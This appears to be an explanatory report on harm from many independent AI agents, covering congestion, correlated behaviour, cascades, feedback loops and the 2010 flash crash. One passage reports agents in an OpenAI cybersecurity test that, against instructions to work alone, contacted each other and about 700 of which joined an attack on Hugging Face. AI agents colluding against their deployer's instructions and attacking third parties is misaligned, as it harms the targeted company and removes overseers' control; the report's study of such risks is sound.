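# Harm from Many Uncoordinated AI Agents That No One Intended

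## What it means for many agents to cause harm that nobody intended

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, to reach a goal. People and companies run these agents for ordinary purposes, mostly without knowing what other people's agents are doing. Sometimes the agents' separate actions add up to harm. For example, a person receives more messages than anyone could read, a share price drops because many programs sell at once, or a website fails because it gets too many automated visits. This can happen even when every agent does what its user asked and no user wanted the result.

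In a hypothetical case, viewers of a viral video wrongly identify a café owner as the person screaming at a delivery rider. Within an hour, 4,000 viewers each ask their own AI assistant to tell the owner what they think, and each assistant sends two civil messages. At 30 seconds a message, the 8,000 messages take about 67 hours to read, more than eight working days, and customers' booking requests are mixed in with them.

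Each viewer's share of those 67 hours is one minute. The owner can read 120 messages in an hour, so the first 60 viewers fill the hour and the other 3,940 push the total past what one person can handle. This is congestion, harm that arises because total use exceeds capacity, though each use is small. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, point out that many social processes work only because there are physical limits on how many people there are and how much each can do. A café's inbox depends on such limits. Without assistants, most of the 4,000 viewers would probably have felt annoyed for a moment and scrolled on.

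In this case, each viewer is both a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and a *deployer*, whoever sets the agent running. These can be different parties, as when a phone company switches on an assistant for its customers. The *provider* is the company that supplies the underlying AI model, and thousands of the assistants may well rely on the same model. The *venue* is the place where the agents meet and act, which here is the café's inbox and in other cases is a stock exchange or a web server. The case has no *orchestrator*, a person or program that directs several agents towards a shared result.

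*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes the core of an agent as a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. An assistant follows this loop when it tries the café's contact form, sees it fail and writes an email instead. *Bot* is a wider term for any program that acts automatically online, including a script that posts the same text every minute. Much of the evidence about real harm comes from simple bots and doesn't always apply to agents.

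### Three tests and four kinds of case

Anyone trying to work out what happened to the café owner needs to ask whether anyone intended the harm, whether anyone directed the agents, and whether the agents communicated.

Harm is unintended in this sense if nobody intended the total. The viewers meant to criticise the owner, but none of them meant to impose 67 hours of reading. A few may have hoped to overwhelm the café with email, but they could not have done so by sending two messages each.

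The test of direction is whether someone orchestrated the agents. A person who only posts the video directs nobody, but one who also includes a ready-made instruction for viewers to paste into their assistants partly directs them, so the answer can fall between yes and no.

Communication covers any channel through which one agent affects another, even if neither sends a message. Reid and colleagues count two agents as linked if they read and write the same files. A market price can also link agents.

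The answers vary independently. The machines in a botnet (a network of computers under one operator's control) can all obey that operator without exchanging a word among themselves, and agents can exchange thousands of messages without any person wanting what comes of it. Applied to four kinds of case, the tests come out like this:

| Kind of case | Did anyone intend the harm? | Did anyone direct the agents? | Did the agents communicate? |
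| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A botnet or propaganda swarm with one operator | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| One company's agents that coordinate against instructions | No person did | The company set them running; the agents then directed one another | Yes |
| Separate agents that influence one another through what they post or trade | No | No | Only through the venue |
| Separate agents that share only a model or a trigger | No | No | No |

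In the familiar case, one operator controls the whole swarm. Hammond and colleagues give two present-day examples. Distributed denial-of-service attacks use many machines to overwhelm a target, and in "brigading", teams of bots or people gang up to downvote or obstruct harmless posts. If one person had rented 4,000 assistants to flood the café's inbox, it would look much the same, and the case would belong in this category.

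A company's agents can also coordinate when the company has told them not to. In 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, about 1,200 of them made contact with each other and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, calls this "unsanctioned coordination".

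That last fact sets such cases apart from the café. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. The deployments range from those where a single organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system to open environments, where agents work through public infrastructure and no central authority exists. A company can at least stop all its agents if they misbehave together, but nobody can stop all the viewers' assistants.

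The rest of this report covers the two remaining kinds, which involve *uncoordinated agents*, meaning agents with different principals, no orchestrator and no agreement among them.

Suppose the viewers' assistants post on the café's public review page instead of writing emails. An assistant that starts late reads the earlier reviews, takes them as evidence that the owner behaved badly, and writes something harsher. This is a *cascade*, a chain in which each action makes further actions of the same kind more likely. Reid and colleagues describe a market version. Many shopping agents switch to the cheapest seller, the seller raises its price in response, and the agents all switch to the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. The agents influence one another only through prices.

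In the original story, the assistants don't have even that much contact. They act alike because one video prompted all their principals, and perhaps also because one model turned "tell them what I think" into two emails where another would have sent one. This is called *correlated behaviour*, meaning that agents act alike more often than they would by chance. Hammond and colleagues note that two AI agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through explicit communication.

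Some standard definitions exclude this case. Reid and colleagues reserve the term "multi-agent system" for agents that can affect what each other does or knows. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent behaviour, which the parts don't show individually, from mere accumulation, and 8,000 emails are an accumulation. The owner has no reason to care about the distinction, but it matters to anyone who wants to prevent a repeat, because there is no interaction to interrupt and the only option is to reduce the number of messages.

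In practice there is no sharp line between the two kinds. If later assistants get an error because the inbox is full and turn to the owner's personal account instead, the earlier messages have changed what those assistants do.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues instead sort failures into three modes, based on the agents' objectives and whether anyone would want the agents to cooperate.

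*Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same objective but fail to achieve it together. To demonstrate this, researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One copy learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as in India. Each rule was sound on its own, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. The experiment is small and the models are old, but it is a useful counterexample to the idea that similarity between agents is always the danger, because these failures came from a difference between the agents, and the unmodified models, which were alike, did well.

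In the survey, *conflict* has a broader meaning than usual. It covers any outcome, among agents whose objectives partly diverge, that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Wars and overfishing both fit this definition. The survey's low-stakes example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. One such user is a nuisance, but if everyone did this, restaurants would appear fully booked while their tables sat empty.

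*Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition. When companies each use their own pricing software, prices may settle above the competitive level without any agreement between the companies. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Hammond and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms adopted from 2017 raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Whether the café case is miscoordination or conflict depends on what the viewers want. If they care only that the owner hears the complaint, they share one objective and have miscoordinated, since a single joint letter would have been enough. If each viewer wants the owner to read *their* message, it is a conflict, even though all 4,000 agree with one another. The distinction matters because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning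 about others. They don't expect this of conflict, where the objectives themselves are in tension and more capable agents may make the outcome worse. Most pile-ons, in which many parties criticise or contact one target within a short time, seem closer to conflict because people generally want their own say. If so, better assistants won't solve the problem by themselves.

The survey also lists seven risk factors for these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Two of them matter most for uncoordinated agents.

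Hammond and colleagues discuss homogeneity under network effects. Training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can do it, so many agents that look different may run on a handful of similar models and share their flaws and biases. This is known as a *monoculture*. The survey also notes an opposing trend, since newer developers had begun to produce strong models more cheaply.

Destabilising dynamics are the runaway effects that can occur when agents respond to one another, as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. Speed makes these effects worse, and competition rewards agents that act faster than their human overseers can. If many trading agents with similar strategies receive the same signal, they will all try to sell at the same moment. Hammond and colleagues warn that sharing a few underlying models could greatly amplify this.

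Emergent agency, the idea that a group of agents might acquire goals or abilities that no member has, gets more attention in discussions of AI risk. The survey calls its treatment of the topic "quite speculative", and the café case does not depend on emergent agency.

Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that most of the risks on their list had not yet emerged. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". Anderson has since described three prominent incidents as importantly multi-agent, but a single organisation or hacking group ran the agents in each one. The incidents are good evidence that agents can act together in harmful ways, but they provide little evidence about agents with thousands of separate principals.

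### Why testing each agent alone can miss the harm

A provider testing the café assistant before release would check whether it writes insults, makes things up or sends 200 messages where two would do, and the assistant would pass. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) state in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that well-behaved components do not always make a well-behaved system, so the effects have to be judged across the whole system.

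*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and states that group dynamics such as cascading failures "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". This is too strong for agents that share only a model or a trigger. If one trial run shows that the assistant sends two messages, a tester could calculate the total by multiplying two by the number of people who will make the same request about the same person in the same hour. But testing the assistant won't reveal that number, because it depends on the public.

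The claim is stronger for agents that influence one another. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) gives the example of a population that produces a cascade amplifying false beliefs, even though no agent in it would spread misinformation on its own. A tester who shows the assistant an empty review page won't see how it behaves after reading 500 angry reviews. The tester could fake the reviews, and that would be worth doing, but Anderson observes that even if such a test produces the worrying behaviour in one agent, it can't show how a larger group would develop from there.

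Small errors are also easy to overlook one at a time. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite tested whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original from the new text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly five percentage points per rewrite. A tester looking at a single rewrite might well accept a loss of that size.

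The obvious remedy is to test agents in groups, but it is hard to see who would do this for uncoordinated agents. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in an essay that no framework requires or even enables AI laboratories to evaluate what happens when their agents interact. By August 2026 Anderson could find hardly any multi-agent tests in the documents that providers publish with new models. Reid and colleagues call the underlying problem a "joint evaluation gap". Each organisation can inspect its own agents, but none can assemble the whole system because other people own the rest. An organisation can test its agents against stand-ins for the missing ones, but the results then depend heavily on its guesses about how other people have set up their agents.

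## Models of how independent agents end up acting together

If nobody can test all the agents together, the best alternative is a model simple enough to work through on paper. Sociologists, economists and network engineers built most of the useful ones before AI agents existed, to describe rioters, shoppers and data packets. The models apply to AI agents only as far as the agents meet the same assumptions. In these models, separate agents produce one large effect because they resemble one another, copy one another, respond to one another in a loop, or use up something they share.

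### Correlation and monoculture

Suppose 4,000 trading agents each buy or sell one share with equal probability. If they decide independently, most of the purchases and sales cancel out. The typical imbalance is about 63 shares, the square root of 4,000.

Now suppose the agents are slightly alike. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's action (how widely it varies around its average) and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents, where 0 means that their actions are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. The variance of the total is the sum of the N individual variances, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average action:

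[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero because the agents' individual quirks cancel out. But ρσ² doesn't contain N, so it stays the same however many agents join. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls this term a floor. The paper applies the formula to what remains of an agent's trading after subtracting the part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value.

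In the example, σ² is 1. The typical imbalance rises from 63 shares to about 405 at ρ = 0.01, and to about 2,800 at ρ = 0.5. With a correlation of 0.01, any two agents make the same choice 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, and a tester comparing them would need tens of thousands of trials to notice the difference.

N correlated agents produce the same variance as N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] fully independent ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, take this formula from survey statistics, where it corrects for respondents who resemble each other. The 4,000 agents count as about 98 independent ones at ρ = 0.01 and as about two at ρ = 0.5. Adding agents barely helps because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.01 even a million agents would count as only about 100. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same ceiling to panels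 of language models that judge other models' answers. When Ross and colleagues tested seven language models on trading decisions, the floor was about half of a single model's variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5.

The ceiling depends on ρ staying the same as the group grows. ρ could fall, for example, if the added agents run on different models. Bertalanič and Fortuna show that the effective number grows in proportion to N only if the correlation falls at least as fast as 1/N, which is a demanding condition. If the 4,000 agents were split evenly among four unrelated models, with a correlation of 0.5 within each model and none between models, they would count as about eight independent agents instead of two.

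The formula also leaves open whether acting alike is bad. If all the agents correctly spot that a share is too cheap, their buying moves the price to where it should be.

Monoculture, where many agents use the same system, is an obvious source of correlated behavior. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a field of identical plants, so people usually worry about a rare shock that hits every user of the system at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether a shared algorithm could also do harm without such a shock.

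In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than its own staff and gives every customer the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate. If that firm ranked the candidates itself, it would have another chance to find a good candidate whom the algorithm had missed.

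Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this loss can outweigh the gain in accuracy under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must still be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that chooses later must do better when the firm ahead of it is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the human evaluators, that each firm would choose whatever its rival did, although both firms would make better hires on average if both kept their own evaluators.

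The result holds for some level of accuracy but not every level, since a nearly perfect algorithm would still improve both firms' hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in total quality in a related hiring market and finds no "grave risk" there, though it leaves other models of monoculture open. So there is reason to worry about monoculture in ordinary conditions, but it seems modest, at least in hiring. The variance formula gives a stronger reason to worry about shocks.

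### Cascades

Unlike correlated behavior, a cascade requires agents to observe one another. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins in, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

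If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

In general, if F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or less, and r(t) is the share who have joined by step t, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when r = F(r). Granovetter applied this rule to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. No more than about six people riot when the standard deviation is below about 12.2, but nearly everyone does when it is slightly higher, even though the average threshold is the same.

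Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Suppose a city's residents have evenly spread thresholds and each crowd is a random draw of 100 of them. More than half of these crowds will have no rioters or just one, because the draw leaves out someone with a very low threshold. The same provocation can therefore fail to start a riot one week and start one the next, even if the city hasn't changed.

Suppose 100 viewers tell their assistants to post a review of the café "if enough other people are complaining", and the assistants interpret "enough" differently. A single assistant could then determine whether the owner gets one bad review or 100. In practice, the outcome probably depends less on any one assistant. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to the exact mix of people. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, if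 one more person joins on a whim, the two people with threshold 2 join too, and then the whole crowd follows. Language models usually vary their answers from run to run, so a gap of one is unlikely to hold back the reviews for long.

People can have a threshold for many reasons, such as feeling safer in a large crowd. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) study one reason, which is that people treat others' actions as a sign that those others know something. In an *informational cascade*, it makes sense for people to ignore their own evidence and copy those who acted before them.

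Suppose each viewer's assistant compares the video with a photo of the café owner to judge whether the owner is the person screaming. Both answers are equally likely before any evidence, and each comparison is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The assistants post their verdicts one after another, without giving reasons. The person in the video is in fact someone else.

The steps follow an example with characters called Ann, Bob and Carol in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). Ann's assistant posts what its own comparison suggests. Bob's assistant can infer from that post what Ann's assistant saw. If its own comparison points the other way, the evidence is evenly balanced and it posts its own result. If both assistants blame the owner, Carol's assistant does better to blame the owner too, even if its own comparison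 suggests that the owner is innocent, because the other two results outweigh its own. Its post therefore reveals nothing about its own evidence. The next assistant is in the same position, so it and every later assistant also blame the owner.

Ann's and Bob's assistants are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, which leaves the evidence level, and the next two assistants start afresh. The crowd therefore ends up wrong in 9 of every 58 cases, or about 16%. If assistants with level evidence toss a coin instead, as in the 1992 paper, the crowd ends up wrong about 25% of the time. A majority vote among 4,000 independent comparisons would almost never be wrong, but here nearly all of those comparisons go unused.

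Informational cascades are also easy to break. Everyone is relying on about two pieces of evidence, so one credible post naming the real person can change the whole crowd's mind. But Bikhchandani and colleagues expect bandwagons driven by conformity or the benefits of joining to become harder to break as they grow. A public correction is therefore a good remedy for the café owner if the crowd is in an informational cascade, but it may do little against these other bandwagons.

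Two of the theory's assumptions look doubtful for AI agents. The first is that each agent understands how the earlier ones reasoned. An assistant that treats 500 reviews as 500 separate investigations will be much harder to correct than the theory predicts. The second is that the agents' evidence is independent. If the assistants share a model that confuses these two faces, they will all make the same mistake, and even a vote won't help.

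### Feedback

In April 2011, Amazon listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for $23,698,655.93. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose lab had wanted a copy, tracked the price and described what happened in the blog post *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using pricing bots. Once a day, profnath's bot set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's to be slightly cheaper. Later that day, bordeebook's bot set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't have the book and needed a margin to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. Either rule works well enough against a seller with a fixed price.

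Together, the rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, each day. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in about 52 days. The prices rose because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If bordeebook had asked for only 0.1% more than profnath, the product would have been slightly below 1 and both prices would have drifted down.

The two pricing bots were not AI agents, they shared no model, and there was no reason for either to copy the other. The case is valuable because the mechanism is clear. Each bot reacted to the other's price, and neither had a price limit. The day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. It is hard to identify anyone who was harmed, since Amazon also listed used copies from $35.54.

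Most feedback is weaker than this and dies out. Suppose one agent sells 100 shares and the price drops, which leads other agents to sell 100r shares, then another 100r², and so on. If r is below 1, total sales are 100 × (1 + r + r² + …), or 100/(1 − r). That is 200 shares if r is 0.5 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, total sales in the model grow without limit, as with the fly book.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, use this multiplier to connect feedback with correlation. In their model of a financial market, r increases with the share of investors who use AI, the correlation between those investors' signals, and how strongly AI predictions feed back into the values they are meant to predict. Without that feedback, r is zero, and correlated signals make prices more volatile but nothing amplifies the losses. Meng and Chen estimate from US institutional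 investors' filings for 2013–2024 that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. That range is a rough guide at best, because they infer the strength of feedback indirectly, from how long prices stay away from fundamental values.

### Congestion

Agents can overload a shared resource without resembling, copying or reacting to one another if its capacity is fixed and each agent can use it with almost no effort or expense. A viewer's message to the café takes up the owner's time and can leave a booking request unread, but the viewer bears neither loss. Even a viewer who could foresee the total would be acting sensibly by sending a message, because holding back one out of 8,000 wouldn't prevent the overload.

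Correlation affects how often this happens. Suppose 4,000 people each have a 1% chance of writing to the café in any given hour, and the owner can read 120 messages an hour. An average of 40 messages arrive each hour. If people write independently, the number will nearly always be between 20 and 60, which the owner can handle. If a single trigger prompts them all at once, no messages arrive in about 99 hours out of 100, and 4,000 arrive in the other. The average is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to how much capacity the owner needs.

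Retrying makes congestion worse. A booking site that can handle 300 requests a second might normally get 250. Agents wait a few seconds for an answer and, if none comes, send the request once more. A brief fault creates a queue. Once the queue takes longer than the agents will wait, the site spends its time answering abandoned requests, so nearly every request fails and is sent twice. The site now gets 500 requests a second, so the queue keeps growing even after engineers fix the fault. To recover, the site needs new requests to drop below 150 a second, although it handled 250 before the fault. If each agent retried three times, the limit would be 75.

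A retry is still sensible for each agent. On a normal day, most failures are momentary and a second attempt succeeds.

Network engineers met this problem early. John Nagle explained that a busy network stays under control as long as only one copy of each packet is in transit, and that serious trouble can start when computers resend packets that are merely late. This happened on the internet in October 1986, when the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40, according to Jacobson in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*.

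*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examined 22 failures at 11 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, in which a system stayed overloaded after the original trigger had gone. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and in over half of the cases engineers had to turn away or reduce traffic to recover. This evidence is much better than that for the other mechanisms, but it comes from conventional software with fixed retry rules. An AI agent may try another route instead, which would move the load from the overloaded system to another one.

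### Telling the mechanisms apart

The sociologist Max Weber pointed out that when it starts to rain and everyone in the street opens an umbrella, they are responding to the rain and not to each other. Granovetter, who discusses the example, accepts that a threshold model is of little interest if nearly everyone would act, or nearly everyone would refuse, regardless of what others do. From a distance, a street full of umbrellas looks the same whether people are responding to the rain or to each other, so an investigator needs more specific observations to tell which is happening.

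| Mechanism | What an investigator would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Correlation | Agents that cannot see one another still act alike, soon after the same outside event |
| Threshold cascade | Agents join one after another, and an agent that sees no earlier participants stays out |
| Informational cascade | Agents go against their own evidence to follow earlier ones, and a credible correction turns them back |
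| Feedback | Each agent's action depends in a regular way on the other's last action, and pausing one agent stops the growth |
| Congestion | Harm begins when total use passes capacity, even if the agents have little in common; if they retry, it outlasts the trigger |

Several of these observations require an experiment, such as hiding the review page from half of the assistants. After the event, an investigator usually has only records and must look for patterns that one mechanism would leave and another wouldn't. Meng and Chen tried this with investment returns. If AI-using investors make the same errors because their signals are alike, their returns should be about as spread out in a crisis as in calm times. If the trouble comes from borrowing, the spread should widen in a crisis as some investors have to sell faster than others. They found that the spread hardly changed among AI-using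 investors (a ratio of 1.08) but widened among the others (1.41). This fits the shared-signals explanation, but the test is weak because the data are quarterly and cover few crises.

The mechanisms can also operate together, as correlation and congestion do in the café's inbox, so signs of one don't rule out the others.

If a model reproduces an event exactly, its assumptions are sufficient to cause such an event, but other assumptions may be sufficient too. Granovetter concedes that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and that inferring them from the order in which people joined would be circular, because every possible order fits some set of thresholds.

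A fair test of a threshold model has to check its predictions against new cases. Granovetter reports one such test by David Dozier, who studied when women in 23 Korean villages began to use family planning. Dozier estimated how thresholds depended on the women's characteristics in 18 villages, then predicted what would happen in the other five. The threshold model did far better than standard statistical methods when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less than half. Granovetter urges caution even about this success, because nobody could have measured some of the characteristics in advance.

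Thresholds should be easier to measure in AI agents than in villagers or rioters. A tester can estimate an assistant's threshold by running it hundreds of times with different numbers of faked reviews. The tester would also have to vary the instructions, because an assistant told to "warn people about this place" may have a very different threshold from one told to "see what happened".

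## What investigations of market crashes found

Financial exchanges are among the few venues that keep records good enough to test these mechanisms. After a crash, regulators can obtain the price, time and account behind every trade and work out who sold to whom, and in what order. The programs in the crashes below were mostly simpler than AI agents and followed rules that people had written. But they worked for separate principals, most of whom had ordinary reasons to trade.

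### How investigators rebuild a crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC gathered data on over 19 billion traded shares and on the best prices offered at each exchange, for every millisecond of the day, for more than 7,800 securities.

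Investigators put such records into a single sequence, sort the accounts into types, and compare how each type traded during the crash with how it traded on normal days. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) did this for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. More than 15,000 accounts traded the contract that week. The records didn't list account types, so the researchers inferred them from behaviour. They classed an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold throughout the three days before the crash without ever holding a large position. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers.

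The order of events and the distance between markets both rule out some explanations, since a cause can't come after its effect and a signal can't travel faster than light. Light takes nearly four milliseconds to travel from Chicago, where the E-mini traded, to Nasdaq's computers in New Jersey. If a share trades in New Jersey two milliseconds after the E-mini moves, the trade can't be a response to that move, though both may be responses to something else.

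Kirilenko and colleagues used trade records, which leave out orders that nobody accepted. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, used a record that also includes the waiting orders at the ten best prices on each side of the market. But they did not have the trading programs' instructions, and nobody can rerun the day with one trader removed. They warn that it is easy to mistake correlation for causation in these conditions.

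A crash can't be rerun, so the nearest substitute is to compare it with a similar day. Aldrich and colleagues chose 9 August 2011, when markets were also under stress and the Chicago exchange handled a record number of messages. For an hour, prices followed much the same path as on the day of the crash, but they didn't suddenly collapse. Stress and heavy message traffic were therefore not enough to cause a crash by themselves. The comparison can't identify what else was needed, because the two days differed in many other ways.

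### The crash of 6 May 2010

Prices had been falling all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. According to the regulators' joint report, quoted by Kirilenko and colleagues, the program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

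At first there were enough buyers, including high-frequency traders, long-term investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold either shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the selling from Chicago to the stock exchanges. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the E-mini and SPY each fell about 3%, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the futures-industry publication FOW.

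High-frequency traders make money by reselling quickly, and as a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts that day. As the selling continued, they increasingly sold to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of total trading volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The joint report calls this a "hot potato" effect.

Waddell & Reed's program could not distinguish this trading from real demand. Its target was 1,800 contracts if 20,000 had traded in the previous minute and 9,000 if 100,000 had, even if the same few contracts were being resold repeatedly. The regulators concluded that the program sold faster as volume rose, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. This is the same kind of feedback that drove up the price of the fly book, except that one side reacted to volume instead of price.

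By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, said the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, after several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts. These sales, worth roughly $60 million, had moved the price by more than 1% in a market where daily trading often exceeded $200 billion.

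That drop triggered an automatic safeguard, which stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still place or cancel orders. By then, the E-mini had lost nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Some firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They hesitated partly because they feared a cataclysmic event they hadn't yet heard about, according to the joint report, which FOW quotes. With so few buyers left, some sell orders matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40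 levels. Many of these trades came from ordinary savers' orders. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

The five-second pause and the labeling of late trade reports may each have helped the market recover. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades had started to arrive late at about the time the crash began, so some traders were seeing old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Perhaps traders came back because they could trust the data again, or perhaps the delays were only a symptom of heavy trading. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the pause or the labels mattered more.

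Kirilenko and colleagues' main finding is that the high-frequency traders didn't change their behaviour. Second by second, their holdings moved with prices in much the same way during the fall as on the three previous days. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively as prices dropped, but they always got rid of contracts quickly. Someone testing these programs on 5 May would probably have found nothing wrong.

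Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2011 draft of their study that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the volatility worse. The published version omits the claim about volatility from its conclusion. It also avoids causal claims about the link between these traders' holdings and prices, because each affects the other.

### The single large seller

The joint report mainly attributes the crash to Waddell & Reed's program combined with the day's poor market conditions. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company replied that 75,000 contracts were a small part of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the market normally absorbs sales of this size.

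The company accounted for only 1.3% of the day's volume, but much of that volume was intermediaries buying and reselling, so a better comparison is with the buyers who were willing to keep what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, during the fall, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. The program had sold about 35,000 by then. If everyone else had traded as they did, removing the program would have eliminated the whole imbalance. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have covered the gap.

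If prices had stayed higher, other investors would not have traded exactly as they did, and might have sold more. The joint report offers a more direct comparison with an earlier sale of similar size by the same company. The company made that sale using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The same number took about 20 minutes on 6 May. This is only one comparison, and market conditions were different, but it suggests that speed mattered more than size.

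The company clearly did not want to cause a crash, since it also lost money. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by the economist Bart Yueshen, estimates that the poor prices cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

### Fragmented markets

*The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) gives a different explanation. About a dozen US exchanges traded the same shares, and arbitrageurs connected them by buying shares where they were cheap and selling them where they were expensive. If arbitrageurs stop, a seller on one exchange can reach only the buyers there, and a sale that all the exchanges together could have absorbed causes a steep fall in the price on that exchange.

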